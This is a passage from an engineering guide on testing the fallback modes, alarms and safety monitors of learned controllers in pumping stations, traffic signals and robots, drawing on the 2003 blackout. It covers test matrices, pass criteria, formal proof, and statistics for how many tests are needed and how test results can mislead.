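The learned controller can stay out of use for long periods for lack of human approval, as happened at the French treatment plants. The utility should set a deadline for each review and name a deputy for the approver.

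### What operators need to know

A single fault can overwhelm operators with alarms. If a lost data link affects 40 pumping stations and each raises five alarms, operators receive 200 at once. The display should combine them into one message that lists the failed link, the affected stations and their current mode. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. To preserve manual skills, it recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

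Missing alarms can be more dangerous than too many alarms. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had worked for over an hour without realising that their computer systems were failing.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The control system was still collecting accurate data, but nothing alerted the operators to changes. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the operator dismissed the information.

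The main alarm server failed at 14:41, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A fallback controller that copies the failed controller's memory runs the same risk, so it should take its starting state from the plant.

Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the technicians did not check with the control room. They learned of the alarm problem from an operator at 15:42. By then, three major lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

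FirstEnergy's system had no way to report that its own alarms had failed. A utility can detect such a failure by sending a test alarm through the whole system every minute and having a separate device sound if the test doesn't arrive. The same test would have shown that the restart had failed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, not to the failure of the alarm software.

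At 12:15 that day, the state estimator at MISO, the regional grid coordinator, gave a poor result because the software still listed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs, normally made every five minutes, and corrected the error. He then forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but wrong information about a second line then kept the estimator from reaching a solution. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began. A return checklist should therefore include every automatic function that staff turned off during a repair, and someone should watch each one run by itself before closing the job.

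## Testing degraded modes before deployment

FirstEnergy's backup server started as designed when the main one failed, but it took over the same stalled alarm program. A test that only checked whether the backup started would have passed. Tests of a degraded mode therefore have to cover the fault, the alarm, the switch to the fallback controller, hours of running on it, and the switch back.

No single test can do all of this. A simulator can run thousands of faults but contains no real pumps, while a crew that disconnects real equipment can run only a few tests. Most of the easier tests should come first, so that engineers can fix errors before anyone risks a real plant. The stages below use fault injection, which means introducing faults on purpose, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real control device runs against a simulated plant.

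| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the mode table | Missing rows, vague triggers, a fallback that needs the failed input | Whether the equipment behaves as the table assumes |
| Simulation with fault injection | The results of thousands of combinations, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Formal proof | That the fallback and switching logic respect a limit in every modelled case | Whether the model matches the plant |
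| Hardware-in-the-loop | Timing, input wiring and firmware errors in the local controller | How real water, traffic or power lines respond |
| Shadow operation | False alarms on live data | How the plant responds to commands or to a switch |
| Site acceptance | That real disconnections lead to the right mode at this site | Rare failures, or behaviour in a severe storm |
| Limited release | Performance and workload in daily use | The effects of running at every site at once |
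| Periodic drills | That the fallback still works years later | Faults that nobody thought to rehearse |

### Review and simulation

At the review, designers, operators and maintenance staff write down how they would test each row of the mode table. If they can't think of a test for a row, it is too vague and needs rewriting.

FHWA's model documents for central signal systems give a verification method for each sample requirement. Brummond and colleagues suggest a demonstration for most functions, such as an operator's command to stop adaptive control, but they specify a test for the requirements to stop adapting when a detector, link or adaptive processor fails. Their sample case for fault management covers diagnostics and the reporting of suspected faults, but a city has to add the size and duration of each fault, the number of repeats and the pass limits.

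Simulation tests should run the learned controller, monitor, fallback and local controller together. As Zheng and colleagues argue, a strong benchmark result for one model does not show that the integrated system fails safely. The software should inject each fault between the simulated sensor and the controller, and record the true value separately for scoring. Otherwise, a dead detector can cause the queue to be missing from the test report as well as from the controller's input, as probably happened with the queue figures in *Sim2Signal*.

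### A test matrix for the wet well

A test matrix lists the factors that could change the result and the values to try for each. The one below is for the wet well described earlier, which overflows at 4.00 m and has a switching level of 3.45 m and an independent float switch at 3.70 m. The values are illustrative.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Fault type | Level readings lost, stuck, too low by a fixed amount, drifting or late; pump capacity reduced |
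| Size | Small, medium or large (for a fixed error, 0.05, 0.20 or 0.80 m) |
| Duration | 30 seconds, 10 minutes, 6 hours or 3 days |
| Plant condition | Dry night; morning peak; storm with the well at 2.00 m; heaviest design storm with the well at 3.40 m |
| Second fault | None; float switch stuck; link to the control centre lost; mains power lost |

These values give 6 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,152 combinations. A simulator can run each one several times with different random rainfall. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so the engineers need a smaller set. A well-chosen set of 24 tests can include every pair of values, such as a stuck reading together with a power cut. The engineers should then add any combination of three or more values that the simulation found dangerous.

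Each test needs an expected result before it runs. A fixed error of 0.05 m is within the sensor's allowance of 0.10 m, so it should not cause a reversion. An error of 0.20 m exceeds the allowance. With that error in the worst storm, the monitor would act when the true level was 3.65 m, and the water would rise another 0.45 m before the pumps reached full speed, overflowing the well. The float switch should prevent this by starting the pumps at 3.70 m. If the float is also stuck, the well should overflow in the simulation. If it doesn't, the engineers have probably made a mistake in the simulator.

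### Pass criteria

The same four measurements can decide most of the tests. For a large level-sensor fault in the wet well, the limits could be:

| Measurement | Pass limit |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | The monitor orders the reversion within 4 minutes of the fault |
| Peak excursion | The true water level never exceeds 4.00 m |
| Time in degraded mode | The fallback runs until a technician has inspected the sensor, with no more than four pump starts an hour |
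| Clean return | The learned controller takes over only below 2.70 m, the pump speed does not jump, and no second reversion follows within an hour |

A slow drift needs a different limit on delay, such as an alarm before the error exceeds 0.10 m.

The contract should also define every rate, because the same term can have different meanings. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which evaluates fault detectors for sensor networks, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false. Many engineers use the term for the share of healthy periods with an alarm. In the earlier example with 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, the rate is 84% under the first definition and 5% under the second. An average delay that covers only detected faults can improve when a monitor misses the difficult ones. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* counts a missed fault's delay as lasting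 until the end of the record, and compares detectors at settings where each misses 5% of faults.

When a reversion prevents an overflow, the alarm before it can look false. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that preventing a failure does not make the earlier alarm false. Test staff should therefore judge whether an alarm was correct by the fault they injected, not by whether the plant was harmed.

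*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a safety monitor. Safety gain is the improvement in safety over the same system without the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor, and availability cost is the performance lost to its interventions. Suppose 1,000 simulated faults cause 300 overflows under the learned controller alone and 20 with the monitor, and perfect control would have prevented them all. The safety gain is 280 overflows and the residual hazard is 20. A monitor that switched permanently to the fallback controller on the first day might score better on both measures, so test results also have to include the availability cost.

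### Proving the fallback and the switching logic

Proof is practical for the simple parts of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that concentrates verification on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, so that nobody has to verify the learned controller.

The engineers would prove that the wet well's level stays below 4.00 m if the fallback takes over anywhere in the recoverable set during any storm up to the design limit. A computer can check every case of the switching logic. The pumping station's table has six basic failures, each present or absent, so there are 64 combinations and 384 ways for one failure to start or clear. If the level sensor fails, and then the data link fails and recovers, the software might restore learned control because the link is healthy again, although the sensor is still broken. An exhaustive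 check could catch this error.

Kaczmarek, in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, used a similar approach for a planned lunar rover. The rover's safety supervisor has five states and 12 transitions, and an exhaustive check confirmed that it always reaches a safe state. Each limit that triggers it, such as a maximum speed, was simple enough to test separately on more than 10,000 artificial states.

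A proof covers only the faults in its model. If the fallback runs on the same computer as the learned controller, the proof doesn't cover an operating system crash, so the hardware tests should include one. The proof's assumptions can also stop being true after deployment. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption still holds, and combines the estimates to predict safety violations. The method worked in two case studies.

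A limit on false alarms is usually easier to prove than a limit on missed faults, because the proof can use a definition of normal operation, while faults can take any form. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, but relies on experiments to measure the monitor's accuracy.

### Tests with real equipment and live data

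In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer generates the electrical signals that the level sensor and pumps would produce, and the station's real local controller responds to them. Engineers can cut a signal, hold it constant or restart the controller during a fault. These tests often reveal timing errors, such as a 60-second timeout that can take almost two minutes to trigger because the firmware checks it only once a minute.

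In Kaczmarek's hardware-in-the-loop trials, the rover's learned controller ran on a real low-power chip and achieved a 92% mission success rate under combined attacks and environmental faults. That result depends on the definition of success. A rover that stops safely may still fail its mission, which is acceptable for a rover, but stopping a pumping station in a storm is also a safety failure.

Engineers get the false-alarm rate from shadow operation, because live data contain oddities that no simulator includes. If the monitor raises no false alarm in a period T, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T. For three months, that limit is one a month. Sixty stations would together collect three months of data in a day and a half, but they would share the same weather, so the result would be weak evidence about the rest of the year.

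Short trials also provide too few runs to set the alarm threshold. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tested monitors for robots, could not set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate from five runs on a real robot. Even if the threshold equals the highest score in five normal runs, the next normal run has up to a one in six chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. A 10% false-alarm rate therefore requires at least nine normal runs, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

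Site acceptance tests should use real disconnections. On a dry day, with a mobile pump standing by, the crew can unplug the level sensor, cut the data link, open the mains breaker and raise the float. They should also ask the control room operator what appeared on the screen, which FirstEnergy's technicians did not do. These tests cannot reproduce storm conditions, but the crew can measure each delay and use it in the formula for the switching level. If the pumps take 7 minutes to reach full flow instead of 5, the switching level has to drop from 3.45 m to 3.35 m.

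In FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, Gettman, Fok and colleagues (2013) advise cities to test exactly what the signals will do when a component goes offline, and to make these tests a central part of any validation study. The signals may run "free", meaning without coordination, or return to a coordinated plan, in which case the city needs to know which one. Some adaptive systems can also stick in one phase or start flashing.

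For the limited release, Gettman and colleagues recommend turning the new system on and off, with about as many on days as off days for each day of the week. Traffic changes less from week to week than between a "before" study and an "after" study a year later. The off days also put the fallback plan into ordinary service. They also suggest measuring quiet periods as well as peaks, and studying data from crashes and roadworks separately instead of discarding them. City officials may resist the off days because the public can see switching the system off as deliberately making traffic worse.

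### How many tests are enough

Suppose the switch to the fallback fails with probability p each time the plant needs it. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the engineers need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
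| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Running 3,000 hardware-in-the-loop tests at 10 minutes each takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running. A crew that disconnected a real sensor once a month would need 250 years to run as many tests. Disconnecting sensors at site acceptance can reveal wiring mistakes, but it can't establish that failures are rare, because 20 successful disconnections show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

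If a test fails and the engineers correct the cause, the count has to start again, because the earlier successes belong to a different version of the controller. The last column applies only if they leave it unchanged.

The tests must also be independent. Running one simulated storm 3,000 times with the same random numbers amounts to a single test. If the engineers inject 10 faults into each of 300 storms, the results within a storm will tend to agree. The equivalent number of independent tests is roughly

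N / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

where N is the total, m is the number of tests per storm and ρ is the correlation between results from the same storm. With ρ at 0.2, the 3,000 tests are worth about 1,070, which rules out a failure rate of 1 in 360 instead of 1 in 1,000. The mix matters too. If 90% of the tests use dry weather, the overall failure rate says little about storms, so the storm tests need their own target.

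### From test results to expected accidents

An uncontrolled event happens when the monitor misses a fault, or when it detects the fault but the fallback fails. With λ faults a year, a miss rate m and a fallback failure rate f, the expected number of uncontrolled events a year is

λ [m + (1 − m) f]

Suppose a station has four serious faults a year, the monitor misses 2% of them and the fallback fails 0.5% of the time. The station would then have 4 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.10 uncontrolled events a year, or about one every 10 years. A utility with 40 such stations should expect about four a year.

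The table shows how the interval for one station changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Average time between uncontrolled events |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| The monitor misses 1% of faults instead of 2% | 17 years |
| The fallback fails 0.25% of the time instead of 0.5% | 11 years |
| 5% of the correct alarms come too late to prevent harm | 3.4 years |
| A quarter of the faults come with a power cut, when the fallback fails 10% of the time | 5.2 years |

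In this example, improving the monitor helps more than improving the fallback, because the monitor causes most of the failures. Late alarms are the largest risk in the table, and a test programme that records only whether the monitor raised an alarm, not when, would miss that risk.

Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) gives this approach a formal basis. As Al-Eryani summarises it, the paper treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors. Tests measure its miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of detection delays, and the model turns these into an upper bound on the risk of failure over a set period. Al-Eryani calls this the strongest existing form of the Simplex guarantee for an imperfect monitor. The guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses when the monitor fails, so there is no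 stable error rate to measure.

The calculation should include false alarms because each one causes a switch that could fail. If the station has 12 false alarms a year and a failed switch is just as dangerous when the learned controller was working properly, false alarms add 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 events a year. The interval between events falls from 10 years to about six.

The measured rates are uncertain. If the 2% miss rate comes from one miss in 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 11%, and the interval between uncontrolled events could be from 45 years to just over two years. Early in a design, there may be no tests. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin et al., 2020) estimates a monitor's error rates without them, using the logic of its rule and data on the detectors that feed it. Such an estimate can help engineers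 choose between designs, but results from real tests should replace it before deployment.

The fallback failure rate also depends on drills, because a fallback can break without anyone noticing while it is idle. If hidden breakdowns happen at a rate of r a year and a drill every T years finds them, the fallback is broken for an average share of the time of about

r T / 2

If the fallback breaks down once in 10 years, the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.4% with monthly drills and 5% with yearly ones. The 0.5% in the example therefore corresponds to drills about once a month. With yearly drills, the station would have an uncontrolled event every three to four years.

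### A switching design that passed in simulation and failed on a robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their path-following robot at three stages. Each prediction step in the table is 0.05 seconds.

| Stage | Tests | Shortest tested prediction that always kept the robot within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the design equations | 4,000 runs | 1 step |
| Detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 10 runs per setting | 10 steps |
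| Real robot on circular paths | 5 to 10 faults per setting | 15 steps |

In 4,000 runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The runs confirmed that the switching logic matched the theory, but another 4,000 would not have revealed the effect of wheel slip.

The second stage came much closer but included too few takeovers. With a 10-step prediction and both fallbacks available, the simulated robot stayed within the limit in all 28 takeovers on a deliberately difficult path. With the same settings, the real robot broke the limit in three of 43 takeovers, or 7%. At that failure rate, even a perfect simulator would show no failures in 28 takeovers about 13% of the time. The researchers could have found the problem earlier by simulating a few hundred takeovers, if the simulator included the cause of the failures.

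With a 15-step prediction, the real robot passed all 24 takeovers that used both fallbacks. This is encouraging, but it rules out only failure rates above about 12%. In the final test, a learned controller drove the robot on an urban track with a 12-step prediction. That was shorter than the only setting that had passed every earlier test. The robot strayed by at most 0.41 m in three runs, with about one brief takeover in each. These runs show that the parts work together, but three are too few to measure risk. The faults in this programme were bad commands, so the results do not cover a stuck position sensor.

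### How tests can mislead

Tests that inject faults one at a time tend to give reassuring results because they leave out common-cause failures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tested monitors for a group of simulated surveillance vehicles. A central monitor detected all three rule violations when every message arrived. With lost messages and radio jamming, it wrongly reported normal operation three times because it could not distinguish missing evidence from the absence of a violation. A test should fail any monitor that reports "normal" when data are missing.

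False alarms can also become more common when several conditions change together, known as compound drift. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs in most simulated tests, but in 19% to 37% under compound drift.

Another mistake is to test the monitor on the kinds of faults that engineers used to tune it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that shows the cost:

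miss rate ≤ δ + 1 / (n + 1) + D

Here δ is the designer's chosen miss rate, n is the number of examples used for calibration, and D measures how much real faults differ from those examples, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). With δ at 5% and 99 examples, the bound is 6% if real faults match the examples. If a fifth of real faults are of a kind missing from the examples, D is at least 0.2 and the bound rises to 26% or more. Testing on a randomly chosen tenth of the examples would not reveal this, because that tenth would lack the same faults. Engineers should instead hold back whole types of fault, for example by tuning the monitor on lost and stuck readings and testing it on drift.

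A simulator can also share the controller's errors. If the learned controller trained in a simulator that assumes new pumps, it will do well in tests with the same simulator even if the station's pumps are worn. A second simulator from another team, or one fitted to recent site data, makes a better test. Checks built into the controller's software can share its errors too. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examined control programs that AI models had written for simulated tasks. In one video game, the programs' built-in checks raised an alarm in 48% of failing cases and 23% of working ones. A separate monitor that the same AI model wrote on request raised an alarm in 75% of failing cases and 8% of working ones. Whoever writes the acceptance tests should likewise start from the mode table, not the controller's code.

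A fallback may pass every drill and still fail in an emergency because nobody has tested it at peak load. Suppose a pumping station has four pumps that each draw 50 A when running and 300 A for a few seconds when starting, on a supply with a 600 A breaker. A drill in dry weather starts one pump and succeeds. In a storm, the fallback starts all four at the same time, they draw 1,200 A, and the breaker trips. The local controller should start the pumps a few seconds apart, and the crew should run all four together at least once, using stored water if it isn't raining.

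### What operators have disclosed

According to Gettman and colleagues, the City of Mesa, Arizona, let researchers turn off an adaptive signal system for about 30 days and run the background coordination plans instead. The researchers compared travel times and other measures of traffic flow in the two modes. Because the change was planned and the equipment was working, the test did not measure how quickly the system would detect a fault or how reliably it would switch to the background plans.

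Other operators' figures have the same limit. In the cooling trial with Trane, about 90 successful daily handovers at a site would rule out a failure rate above 3% for planned handovers, but not for those that follow a sensor fault. The data from the French treatment plants show that fixed thresholds can run a plant for long periods, which is good evidence that the fallback works but not that the monitor does.

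The published accounts of the San Anselmo and Beijing traffic systems do not cover camera failures, so a city that wants to buy a similar system should ask the supplier which faults it injected, how many times it repeated each test, which alarms were missed or late, and when the system failed to switch to a degraded mode. The city could also publish the answers, since other cities need them too.

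### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to the version that the engineers tested. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the specifications for a learned component have version numbers and change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. The test record should also have version numbers and change with them. Gettman and colleagues give new control methods, controller interfaces, detector types and upgraded hardware or firmware as reasons to repeat the component-failure tests.

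Not every change requires every stage.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained learned controller | Simulation, shadow operation and limited release |
| New alarm threshold or monitor model | Simulation, shadow operation and a real disconnection |
| New fallback settings | Simulation, proof and a drill at peak load |
| New firmware in the local controller | Hardware-in-the-loop and all the site disconnections |
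| New pump, detector or road layout | Review of the mode table, simulation and proof with an updated model, and site acceptance |

The monitor needs to be tested again whenever the controller is retrained, even if the monitor itself has not changed. For example, the new controller may keep the well fuller, which leaves less time to detect a fault.

The time needed for testing limits how often a utility can update its controller. If the simulator completes a 10-minute test in two seconds, 3,000 tests take under two hours. A controller that retrains every night can therefore finish the simulation suite before morning, but not three weeks of hardware tests. The utility can accept small nightly changes based on simulation, as long as the fallback, switching logic and hard limits stay the same, and save larger changes for a release every few months.

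Engineers should test the old and new versions of a controller on the same simulated faults. Suppose the old version failed 10 of 3,000 tests and the new one fails eight. The total is lower, but if the old version passed six of those eight tests, the update has introduced new weaknesses, and engineers should examine each of the six before release. They also need some tests that the developers never see, because a team that keeps adjusting a controller until it passes a fixed set of tests will eventually fit it to those tests.

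Monitors that adjust themselves in operation raise the same problem more often. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared two rules for updating an alarm threshold. When the threshold changed after every run, including failed ones, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failing runs. When the threshold changed only after successful runs, the monitor flagged 94% of failing runs, with false alarms at 8%. An operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would have preferred the first rule. The remedy is to inject a few known faults into a copy of the live monitor every week, and to restore the live monitor's last tested settings if the copy starts to miss them.
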